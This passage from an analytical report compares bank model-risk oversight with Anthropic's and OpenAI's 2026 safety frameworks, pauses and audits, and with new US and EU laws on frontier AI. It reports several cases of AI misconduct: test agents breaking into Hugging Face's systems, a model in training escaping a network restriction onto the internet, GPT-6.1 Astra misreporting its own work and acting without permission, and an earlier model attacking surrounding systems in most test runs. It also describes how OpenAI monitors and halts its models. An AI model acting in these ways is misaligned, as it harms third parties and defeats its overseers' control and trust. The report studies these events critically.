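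However, both banks had already exceeded their limits, and there is no public evidence that Anthropic had built a model its policy forbade. Anthropic also changed its rule publicly and in advance, while Silicon Valley Bank's full board may never have heard about the bank's breaches.

Competitors also affect AI developers differently from banks. If JPMorgan had sold some of its credit derivatives, its risk would have fallen, and no rival could have put that risk back on its books. If Anthropic stops training a model, another company may build the same capability a few months later, and the public may be hardly any safer. This is a real argument against pausing alone, but any developer in a close race can make it, and none will pause if they all accept it.

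Anthropic's case is worse than the banks' in one respect, because no government examiner was in a position to object when it rewrote its policy. Both banks had examiners who could have objected to the new figures, even if they were slow to do so.

Anthropic has continued to rewrite its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Version 3.4 lists nine versions since 2023, five of them between February and July 2026. It is hard to hold a company to a policy that changes every few weeks, just as JPMorgan's repeated changes of formula made it hard to compare the bank's risk between quarters. But some revisions added oversight. According to Anthropic, version 3.2 gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, the power to request outside reviews of risk reports and to approve the reviewers.

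Anthropic has since delayed training new models, though no pledge required it to. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report that draws on TechCrunch, says the company postponed the initial training of new advanced models by six weeks and said the decision was unrelated to any safety incident. We don't know why Anthropic waited, so we can't count this as a case of a safety finding changing a decision. It does show that a company in close competition can wait six weeks when it chooses to.

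### High and Critical at OpenAI

OpenAI first published its *Preparedness Framework* in December 2023 and has kept its two main thresholds, High and Critical. Under the framework, OpenAI does not release a model at the High level until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. At the Critical level, it must also do this during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. A Safety Advisory Group of senior staff recommends safeguards, and the company's leadership decides.

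A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and turn them into working attacks without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. OpenAI released the first model that it treated as High in cybersecurity in February 2026.

Six months later, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, announced that the company could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a model still in development. OpenAI based this conclusion on a few days of tests and on expert assessments. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, without waiting for firm evidence that the model had reached Critical. At JPMorgan, by contrast, the reviewers let the office use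 the new model despite known faults that still needed fixing.

On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that Astra was Critical, the first of the company's models to reach that level. In tests, Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and combined them into working attacks. OpenAI delayed parts of the model's development and release, then offered its most advanced cyber abilities only to a small group of testers, with a programme for defenders to come later. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that the new safeguards might also mistakenly block ordinary customers' legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity.

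A Critical designation therefore sets a condition on release but does not ban it. OpenAI took 25 days to move from "cannot rule out" to judging that its safeguards were good enough. In OpenAI's tests with adversarial prompts, Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Refusals are one of several layers of protection, so the remaining 8.5 percent need not have led to an attack. But "sufficiently" has no numerical threshold, so the company could have reached the same verdict if Astra had refused 80 percent. In November OpenAI released a second Critical model, GPT-6 Cyber, to a small group of vetted customers and planned to widen access within weeks, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

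### Two pauses and a shelved model

*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 18 August, describes OpenAI's first training pause. For two weeks, the company stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training by trial and reward, on its latest models intended for release. It held back its largest planned run for longer, until 28 August. It also extended its monitoring, which took roughly a fifth as much computing power as running the monitored models.

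OpenAI's new automated monitoring looks for signs such as unauthorised access and is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting them. For the most serious alerts, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, which is a useful default. A run could therefore continue for about an hour after the first sign of trouble, with nearly all of that time spent on judgement. IT之家, a Chinese technology site, reports in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* that a newer control system can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

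The second pause began after a model in training got past a network restriction on 20 September and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI halted training and testing of its most capable models for 11 days.

In the same month, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a finished model. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by thezvi, quotes the Wall Street Journal's interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. She said the model was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and had not done, and more prone to continue tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. OpenAI still hoped to train later models from the same base. Chief executive Sam Altman said the decision was normal, since the model would not have been good for users.

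Commercial and safety reasons both supported the decision. Altman's description could mean that safety had little to do with it, since no company wants to sell an assistant that lies about its work, but it was safety tests that revealed the problem. OpenAI also gave up a chance to catch up with Anthropic, which, according to Mowshowitz, had a clear lead among the most capable models at the time.

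### The July incident and the limits of the framework

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for cyber skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's safety framework is supposed to prevent severe harm, so it matters whether the framework applied to a test.

For the most part, it apparently did not. Astra, the first model OpenAI designated as Critical, was not involved, so the agents in July ran on models rated no higher than High. At that level, the framework's central duty begins at release. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document written partly to satisfy laws in California and the European Union, similarly has a risk process that covers released models but only some internal uses.

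OpenAI wrote in August that it had concentrated its monitoring on staff use of frontier models and on large training runs, which it considered the most dangerous, and that it had not monitored every run in which a model could use tools. It later tested the safeguards it had for customers at the time of the incident and concluded that they would have prevented it. This is OpenAI's own retrospective judgement, but if it is right, OpenAI protected the public better from its released models than from the models it ran internally.

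The framework also has a sequencing problem that banks don't face. Testing a mortgage model on old data can't lose a bank any money, but to learn whether an AI model can carry out a serious cyberattack, a developer has to let it try, often with some safeguards off. The framework's strictest precautions for development apply once a model has reached Critical, which staff find out by testing it. This means that one of the riskiest things the company does takes place before those precautions are due. OpenAI has reduced the problem by acting when it "cannot rule out" that a model has reached a threshold, and it now requires monitoring for all training and testing in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools.

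DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*, a reprint of a New York Times investigation, reports that two employees wrote to executives months earlier that the company was not properly monitoring new models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible to keep the releases on schedule. The reporters saw the messages, so the warning is well documented. According to the employees, who spoke anonymously, OpenAI added no security measures. A company spokesman said that OpenAI took such concerns seriously but recognised a need to move faster. The exchange resembles the one at JPMorgan, where staff urged the model reviewers to hurry while the office was over its limit.

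### Framework, incident or publicity?

| Decision in 2026 | What prompted it | Apparent role of the framework |
|---|---|---|
| July: suspend internal access to a model built for long tasks | Failures in staff use that earlier tests had missed | None stated |
| August: pause Astra work that lacked stricter controls | Tests that could not rule out Critical | Direct |
| August: stop some training for two weeks | The July incident and Astra's early results | Partial |
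| September: restrict Astra's cyber abilities | The Critical designation | Direct |
| September: stop training and testing for 11 days | A model's unauthorised internet access | Small |
| September: shelve GPT-6.1 Astra | Dishonesty and overstepping in internal tests | Small |

The framework's clearest effects are the two decisions that followed from Astra's rating. It gave staff a definition written in advance and required them to act once a model met that definition. Even these effects are hard to isolate, because OpenAI might have restricted Astra's cyber abilities without any framework. It rated the model within weeks of the July incident, when a careless release would have looked terrible.

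OpenAI gave different accounts of the two-week pause. In August it said it had slowed down because of both the July incident and Astra's results. In September it wrote that it had paused the training after the incident to strengthen its infrastructure, and did not mention the rating as a reason. The later account suggests that the incident mattered more.

GPT-6.1 Astra is harder to classify, because the framework's thresholds measure a model's capabilities and this model failed on its behavior. OpenAI wrote in September that the framework requires it to slow or stop whenever it can't adequately safeguard a system. On that reading, the framework accounts for every row of the table. But almost any pause can be attributed to such a broad duty afterward, so we can't use it to determine which pauses the framework caused.

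Employees had warned privately about the lack of monitoring, and nothing changed. After the break-in, OpenAI monitored far more of its testing and accepted long delays to do so. This contrast is the best evidence that the incident prompted changes the documents had not. It does not prove that the executives cared only about publicity, because an incident is also stronger evidence of a problem than an email. The effects of the publicity and of the incident itself are nearly impossible to separate, since outsiders learned of the break-in soon after it happened. Lawsuits can explain less, because all the decisions in the table came before California sued in November (ITPro, *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*), though executives may well have expected legal action.

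The shelved model is the strongest evidence on the other side. OpenAI gave up the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after staff found a problem in private. The model had not harmed any outside company, and OpenAI could probably have released it with a reassuring system card. The first row of the table is a smaller case of the same kind. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the company suspended access after the unexpected failures, turned them into new tests and restored limited access only after adding safeguards.

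### Safety cases, and how one failed

On 28 September, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to complete structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) points out that safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. OpenAI's proposal differs mainly in requiring one before training continues, which would close some of the gap that the July incident exposed.

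卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on a Chinese financial site, sets out how the procedure would work:

1. The team that wants to train the model writes the case. It covers how training will discourage bad behaviour, how the company will contain the model and how it will monitor it. The team also has to check whether the model recognises tests and changes its behaviour in them.
2. A colleague from another team writes a dissent that looks for holes in the argument and assesses the risk independently. The training team has to reply.
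3. The case goes to senior leaders, including the head of research or a vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Any one of them can veto the run.
4. If nobody responds to a high-priority alert in time, training pauses automatically. If somebody discovers a flaw that undermines the case, such as a new security hole, a plan to pause all affected runs takes effect.

The leaders in charge of a run would be personally accountable for its safety case, and OpenAI would consider this in their performance reviews. After a serious incident, the company would publish its findings.

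Britain's Royal Air Force completed a safety case for its Nimrod patrol aircraft in 2005. In September 2006 a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior lawyer who investigated the loss for the government, concluded in the Nimrod Review of 2009 that a careful safety case would have prevented it. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* reproduces the passage in which he blamed "a widespread assumption by those involved that the Nimrod was ‘safe anyway’" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. He wrote that the work, which the Ministry of Defence had outsourced, became essentially "a paperwork and ‘tick-box’ exercise". In his speech *“PIPER 25” OIL & GAS UK CONFERENCE*, published by the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, he recalled that the work produced a large amount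 of paper declaring the aircraft safe but missed obvious risks.

The Nimrod safety case started from its conclusion and collected support for it, so more documentation would not have helped. Haddon-Cave wanted to rename safety cases "risk cases", presumably to make authors look for danger first. The government accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations but rejected that one, according to a presentation by Britain's Military Aviation Authority (MAA, 2014).

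OpenAI's compulsory dissent is aimed at the same mistake and is the best part of the proposal, because it assigns someone to argue that the run is unsafe. The vetoes also help, since they would let one worried executive stop a run that a majority vote would allow. But the head of research and the chief scientist both have an interest in the run going ahead, so much depends on the head of safety. Mowshowitz would like the board and technical staff to have vetoes as well, so that the power isn't limited to one level of management. He considers the list far better than current practice but doubts that carrying out all of it would amount to a real safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

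It is also unclear how binding the procedure is. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) said that the company had introduced safety cases and that a model needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use and from there to release. The same post says only that the Safety Advisory Group "may" review these determinations.

### Who would write the dissent?

A dissent is useful only if its author is willing to annoy colleagues, and several events in 2026 raised doubts about that willingness at OpenAI. David Robinson, who helped to draft the Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches, resigned and published his reasons in October. According to The Business Times' *‘Time for trial and error is over’*, he wrote that the company was falling short of the level of care he thought necessary as it sprinted from one launch to the next. OpenAI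 replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down, and by then this was true.

That month OpenAI also dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reports that the company accused them of mishandling sensitive information and denied that their safety concerns played any part. The researchers warned that the dismissals could discourage others from speaking openly. That could happen even if the accusation is fair, which outsiders can't judge without the evidence, because colleagues may still suspect that the three were fired for raising concerns.

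The structure of OpenAI's safety staff is also in dispute. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team responsible for the framework's assessments in July, but OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

### The four questions for both companies

OpenAI's reviews could come out negative, and some did. The company defined the Critical level before any model reached it, and GPT-6.1 Astra failed tests that its predecessor had passed. The process is weaker after a finding, when OpenAI decides whether its own safeguards are sufficient without a fixed standard to meet. Anthropic defined failure more clearly in 2023 than it does now, and it is hard to say what a risk report would have to contain for Anthropic to stop.

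Decision-makers at OpenAI acted on negative findings several times between July and September, even though doing so somewhat hurt the company. They did not act on the employees' warning before the incident, when acting would have hurt the company least. There is less evidence about Anthropic. Its third set of safeguards took effect in 2025 under the old policy. The evidence under the new policy is the six-week delay, but the reasons for it are unclear.

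Both companies have begun to compare their judgements with events. OpenAI used the July incident to build a new test of whether a model would attack surrounding systems instead of doing its assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted such an attack in 56 percent of runs and Astra in none. That is a large improvement, but if the test had 100 runs, for example, zero attempts would still be compatible with a true rate of up to 3 percent, and a company may run thousands of agents at once. A good result for one model also does not carry over to the next. Within a month of OpenAI publishing this result, a different model of its had gone onto the internet without permission, and it had a successor to Astra that it could not release.

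Readers can also compare what Anthropic planned in its roadmap with what it did. In April, the company announced that it had met two goals, to launch some ambitious research projects and to complete an internal report on data retention and safeguards. Both goals describe activities, which a company could complete without making any model safer. Anthropic replaced the first with more detailed goals for the projects, which is an improvement if those goals describe results.

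OpenAI ranked its work by risk, as a bank ranks its models, and put staff use and large training runs at the top. That was a reasonable guess, but it left out the tests that led to the break-in. As with a bank's low-tier models, the lack of scrutiny of those tests made it harder to notice that the ranking was wrong.

The remaining obstacle for both companies is that caution puts a developer at the greatest disadvantage when its competitors aren't also cautious. According to InfoCom, OpenAI has said it had to decide on its pause without knowing whether other laboratories had comparable standards. It now proposes shared capability limits, under which every developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before its models passed a given level. It suggests measuring capability partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. The figures OpenAI has published come from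 its internal code, so outsiders can't check them, and the proposal doesn't specify who would enforce the limits.

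## Laws that require frontier developers to publish frameworks and be audited

No one enforces OpenAI's proposed limits, but governments have already turned parts of the companies' own frameworks into law. California and New York require the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and the European Union gets a similar result through a code of practice. Illinois will also require those developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 2028. The auditor will mainly check whether the company kept the promises in its own framework. The Illinois statute mostly leaves it to the company to decide whether those promises are worth making.

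### From a code in Brussels to an accord in Washington

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning large-scale harms such as help with biological weapons. By default, this requirement covers any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Independent experts drafted the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice for the European Commission in 2025, and its safety and security chapter sets out one way to comply. Signing the code is voluntary, but the duties in the Act apply either way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, while Meta refused.

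A signatory writes a safety framework and a report on each model, and gives both to the Commission's AI Office. The public may see only summaries. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's duties on these models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through appointed experts, and require a developer to restrict or withdraw the model. It can also fine the developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

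In the United States, states acted before the federal government. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a stricter bill in 2024 and signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) a year later. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework, comply with it and issue a report with each new model. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called this a "very light-touch approach" in its analysis of the bill.

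New York amended its RAISE Act in March 2026 to closely track the Californian law, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amended act takes effect in January 2027. Unlike the Californian law, it creates an office with the power to write rules (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The office is part of the Department of Financial Services, which supervises the state's banks and insurers.

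Lawmakers in California and New York considered compulsory audits but dropped them. LegiPlex's *Artificial intelligence models* summarises a version of SB 53 that required annual independent audits, and MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* reports that earlier drafts of the RAISE Act also included audits. Illinois kept the requirement in SB 315, which passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first US law to require third-party audits of large AI developers. All three state laws apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold, and impose the heavier duties only on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

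On 9 September 2026, Newsom signed two more California bills, which regulate AI auditors but do not require any frontier developer to hire one. Under SB 813, whose enacted text appears in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency will designate "independent verification organizations" with expertise in assessing AI risks, and has until January 2028 to write the criteria. AB 1405 sets up a public registry of AI auditors. From 2029, nobody may sell or carry out an audit of compliance with state law without registering, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Illinois will require frontier developers to be audited but will have no register of auditors.

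The last of these regimes is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page agreement that President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary and covering internal controls, audits and board oversight. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign, according to *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* (Hindustan Times). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court.

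| Regime | What the developer writes | Who reads it | Who chooses and pays the auditor | What the auditor may see | What can follow a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | Framework and a report on each model | AI Office, and the public in summary | Developer, for outside tests of the model | Enough of the model to test it | Orders to change or withdraw the model, and fines |
| California SB 53 | Framework and a report with each new model | Public | No audit required | No audit required | Civil penalties |
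| New York RAISE Act | Much the same as in California | Public and the new state office | No audit required | No audit required | Civil penalties |
| Illinois SB 315 | Much the same, and a summary of the audit | Public and state officials, with redactions | Developer | Materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit | Publication, and a penalty of up to $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Nothing new | The auditor's report goes to the client | Developer, if it wants an audit | Largely left to the two sides | Nothing automatic, though a court may consider the audit |
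| White House accord | Nothing it has to publish | A committee of the company's board | Developer | Not specified | The committee is responsible for repairs |

### What an Illinois auditor will do

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* concerns "catastrophic risk", which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes its developer's or user's control.

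From 2028 a large developer must have a framework that covers ten subjects, including the thresholds it uses to identify dangerous capabilities, its safeguards, the security of its unreleased models and the risks of using models inside the company. It then chooses and pays an auditor. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor must have experience working with specialists in frontier AI safety, but no official approves the choice, and the developer may keep the same auditor indefinitely.

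The auditor may see all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. The company can require the auditor to read sensitive documents on company premises, and can restrict copying and note-taking. It is unclear whether "materials" includes interviews with staff or direct tests of a model. An auditor who can read test reports but not rerun a test is in a weaker position than a bank validator, who should replicate at least some results.

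The auditor then writes and signs a report on whether the company has "substantially complied", any material deviations and the reasons for them, and how the company could improve compliance. Within 30 days the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. It may redact trade secrets and anything that could endanger security or public safety, but must describe what it removed and why.

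Officials can ask for access to the report, but the company may make the same redactions in their copy. The law exempts any unredacted report the state holds from freedom-of-information requests, so its drafters evidently expected officials to hold some, but it gives officials no clear right to demand one. Bank examiners, by contrast, can read a validator's entire report, including the parts that embarrass the bank.

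Illinois has learned one lesson from laws like New York City's on hiring software, under which nobody knows how many employers should have been audited. From 2027, the state will require every large frontier developer to register and will publish the list, so a missing audit will be easy to notice.

### Keeping a promise and making a good one

A conformity audit checks whether a developer followed its own framework, while an adequacy audit checks whether following that framework would keep the risk acceptably low. Developers write their own frameworks, so a developer that promises little can pass a conformity audit more easily than one that promises a lot.

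Suppose two developers each build a model that breaks into 6 of 20 practice networks. The first has promised not to release a model that breaks into more than two unless outside specialists have tested its safeguards for at least 15 working days. The company moves the launch to an earlier date, gives the specialists 12 days, and releases the model. The second has promised only to test for dangerous cyber skills and have its leaders consider the results. The leaders discuss the results for an hour and release the model without outside testing.

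A conformity auditor has to report a deviation at the first company, which faces bad publicity and perhaps a penalty. The second company kept its promise and gets a clean report. Anyone who compares the two audits would conclude that the second company is more careful, even though the first did 12 more days of outside testing. The first company also has a good reason to delete the 15-day promise from next year's framework.

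Illinois law lets a company materially change its framework without anyone's approval, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause through a public change of this kind, so an auditor applying its current policy would have no comparable promise to check.

The statute fairly clearly requires a conformity audit. It calls for an "independent audit of compliance with the requirements of this Section", and the section requires a company to publish, implement and comply with a framework that "describes how" it approaches the ten subjects. The section does not set the thresholds or specify how effective the safeguards must be. The second company in the example would have to describe a threshold, but it could choose a very high one.

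Some parts of the section go further. The auditor must assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether it has "empowered" the senior staff responsible for them. That gives the auditor a reason to ask whether the head of safety can delay a launch, which is close to what bank supervisors mean by effective challenge. The section also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If the second company told the public that its safeguards were rigorous, an auditor could ask what supported the claim. But the company has a defence if the statement was made in good faith and was reasonable at the time, so a vague framework with equally vague publicity would probably pass.

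The July break-in at Hugging Face shows that a conformity audit can miss risks from internal use. The central duty in OpenAI's framework at the High level began only at release, so an auditor who checked that duty in June might have found nothing wrong. Illinois improves on this by requiring frameworks to cover risks from internal use and companies to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of those risks. Each company still decides how much to promise about internal use.

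Conformity audits are still useful. At JPMorgan, nobody checked whether the office had automated its spreadsheets, and a conformity auditor would quickly have found out. It also doesn't make much sense to argue about whether a company's framework contains the right tests until someone has established that the company runs them.

### Proposals for stronger audits

The EU code requires signatories to assess, at least once a year, both whether they followed their framework and whether its measures are appropriate to the risks. They do this themselves and give the result to the AI Office. If Illinois also required its outside auditors to assess whether the measures are appropriate, it would close much of the gap without writing any thresholds into law.

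*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood et al., 2025) focuses on whether developers follow their frameworks. It examines the choices that determine whether a review is worth having, including who conducts it, what information they use, how they judge compliance, what becomes public, how the findings affect development and when the review takes place. For each choice, it sets out minimalist, more ambitious and comprehensive options. Illinois has settled some of these choices and left others to the company. Its yearly timetable is a weakness because a developer may release several models between audits, and the auditor may not examine a decision until months after it mattered. The statute also does not specify how a finding should affect the next release.

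*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Miles Brundage and co-authors, proposes broader audits. Auditors would use secure access to non-public information to verify companies' claims and to evaluate their systems and practices against outside standards. Four AI Assurance Levels would show how much checking an audit involved. The lowest level is an audit of limited duration, and the highest is continuous verification that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor.

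Such a scale would stop companies from using the word "audited" for very different amounts of work. An annual audit of documents that the company selects and may not let the auditor copy would presumably belong near the bottom. But a high level means only that we can be confident in the auditor's conclusion, and that conclusion might be just that the company followed a weak framework. The paper's call for outside standards therefore matters at least as much as its levels.

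An earlier draft of California's SB 813 would have created a graded system, with minimum standards for meeting the law and advanced standards for systems that substantially exceeded it, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The enacted version has no such division. The agency must still consider whether a verification organisation can assess the risks of a system in operation, an ability that an adequacy audit requires. The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls the framework "voluntary" and "flexible", so developers can choose whether to be assessed in this way.

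The draft history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) also shows that lawmakers changed how the bill would reward companies that volunteer. In one version, if someone sued over harm from a certified model, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the plaintiff proved otherwise. That would have given developers a strong reason to seek a certificate and an equally strong reason to find the easiest certifier. Under the final text, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a case, which removes most of the danger that developers will look for an easy certifier, but also much of their incentive to volunteer.

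### Cost, secrecy and the shortage of auditors

For developers of this size, cost is the weakest of the usual objections to an audit. A $2 million audit (an invented figure) would cost the smallest company that Illinois covers 0.4 percent of its revenue, and the leading developers a much smaller share. Staff time and delays to releases could cost more than the fee. The state also has to pay to supervise the auditors. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) reports an estimate of $5 million to $10 million a year for an earlier version of the registry. That is small compared with the harms in question, but a state may not keep paying it, and New York City's enforcement of its hiring law shows how little a legal duty can achieve when it is underfunded.

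Secrecy is a more serious concern. A good audit of cyber risks would give outsiders details of unpatched flaws and ways around a model's safeguards, and everyone who knows them is another target for thieves. Homewood and colleagues think that developers can reduce the risk by borrowing practices from other industries. Illinois permits such precautions, including review on the company's premises. But if the precautions include a ban on taking notes, the auditor will struggle to support a critical finding when the company disputes it months later. A reasonable compromise would let the auditor keep full working papers on a secure system at the company, provided the company could not alter them. The published report could then stay short without weakening the evidence behind it.

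The shortage of auditors is the hardest problem, at least for the next few years. Few people can judge whether a test of a model's cyber skills was sound, and many of them work for the developers or want to. Under the EU code, signatories need outside evaluators for a model unless it is similar to one already known to be safe, or they have looked for qualified evaluators and found none. The second exception is a realistic allowance for the shortage, but it also gives signatories a reason not to search hard.

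Supporters of compulsory audits can reply that people will train for the work once companies have to buy it, and Illinois gives them until 2028 to prepare. This argument is plausible for conformity audits, which resemble what accounting and security firms already do. It is less convincing for adequacy audits, because few people have good judgement about a technology that changes every few months.

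A small pool of experts also creates conflicts of interest, and California's lawmakers seem to have relaxed their rules on these as AB 1405 went through the legislature. A draft would have stopped auditors from taking a job with a company within 12 months of auditing it, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. The enacted bill stops them from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are taking part in the audit, so they can apply for one as soon as it ends. It adds a general ban on interests that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence, and a strict agency could interpret that ban broadly. Relaxing the rules may have been necessary to have enough auditors.

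Adequacy audits are also difficult because there is no agreed standard for how safe a frontier model should be. Without one, a private firm paid by the developer would in effect decide how much risk the public should bear. But an auditor can still check whether the evidence supports the developer's own conclusion, for example whether a two-day test could have detected the danger it was meant to rule out. If the developer claims that its safeguards make a serious attack very unlikely, and they fail in one attempt out of ten, the auditor can report that the claim is unsupported and leave a regulator to decide how much risk is acceptable.

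### What would follow from a bad audit

Most of these regimes require a developer to meet only the standards it sets for itself. A developer violates the state laws if it breaks its own framework or doesn't publish what they require. Signatories of the EU code also define what level of risk is acceptable and must not go ahead if a model exceeds it, but the Commission can reject their reasoning. The White House accord asks an outside auditor or evaluator to check whether a company's controls "are operating as intended" (quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). Because the company decides what it intended, this is also a conformity audit. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord has no common auditor or single testing method, although the companies have agreed to meet and develop standards.

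The Commission also has by far the greatest power to act on a bad result. For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, the maximum fine would be $600 million in Europe and $1 million for a first violation in Illinois. Illinois officials cannot block a release because of an audit, and the company need not follow the auditor's recommendations. Publicity may therefore influence developers more than the fine, particularly if their business customers have to justify their choice of supplier. DLA Piper (2026) leaves open whether the public reports will have any such effect.

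The accord does at least call for each company to have an independent board committee that receives the reports and makes sure problems get fixed. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms of the day as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Silicon Valley Bank's risk committee knew about the breached limits, but there was no evidence that the full board did. Nobody outside an AI developer would learn of a similar failure there, because the accord does not require the companies to publish anything.

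The regimes do less to compare a developer's judgements with what later happens. The EU code comes closest, since signatories must keep monitoring a released model and update their report if their reasons for releasing it no longer hold. The states collect reports of serious incidents, but define them so narrowly that they will have very few cases to learn from. In Illinois an incident generally counts only if somebody is hurt, if the harm is on the scale of a catastrophic risk, or if a model deceives its developer to get around its controls in a way that materially increases that risk. The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody as far as we know, so OpenAI might not have had to report it unless its agents had deceived it in that way.

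The revenue and computing thresholds sensibly focus the laws on the largest developers, but a small company with an unusually dangerous model escapes the Illinois audit. The audit covers the whole section without ranking requirements by risk, so the auditor has to check whether a company listed the languages its model supports as well as whether it followed its rules on biological weapons. The phrases "substantially complied" and "material deviations" let an auditor concentrate on what matters, but they also let a cautious auditor spend most of the time on items that are easy to verify.

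All these judgements are based on the texts, because there is hardly any practice to examine. SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and the Commission has had its enforcement powers only since August. The RAISE Act, the Illinois audit and California's two laws on auditors have no track record yet, and the accord has no deadlines against which to measure its record.

### Federal rules that could replace the state laws

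Federal law could still displace the state duties. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, although an executive order cannot repeal a state statute by itself. Congress could override state laws, but in July 2026 DLA Piper described three similar ones as an emerging national standard "in the absence of a federal statute". OpenAI has endorsed building a national standard through state laws and calls it "reverse federalism", according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. The signatories of the White House accord left open the possibility of turning its four steps into law.

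Illinois can let developers meet designated federal requirements instead of its own, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The federal requirements must be at least substantially equivalent to the state's, including on independent audits and incident reporting. The accord would probably not qualify, because it does not cover incident reporting.

The federal government also has a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models, which followed an executive order of 2 June. In August, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the government was not releasing it. On 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump to publish it, objecting to a confidential process that gives the government priority access to frontier systems. Government experts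 may well examine a model more thoroughly in private than an auditor paid by the developer would. But while the framework is secret, outsiders cannot tell whether a model could fail the review or what would happen if it did.

If Congress overrides state laws with a federal law based on what the California and New York laws have in common, companies would still have to publish their frameworks, but the Illinois audit requirement would end, possibly before anyone has carried out an audit.

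## Testing against outcomes: bank backtests and a frontier AI counterpart

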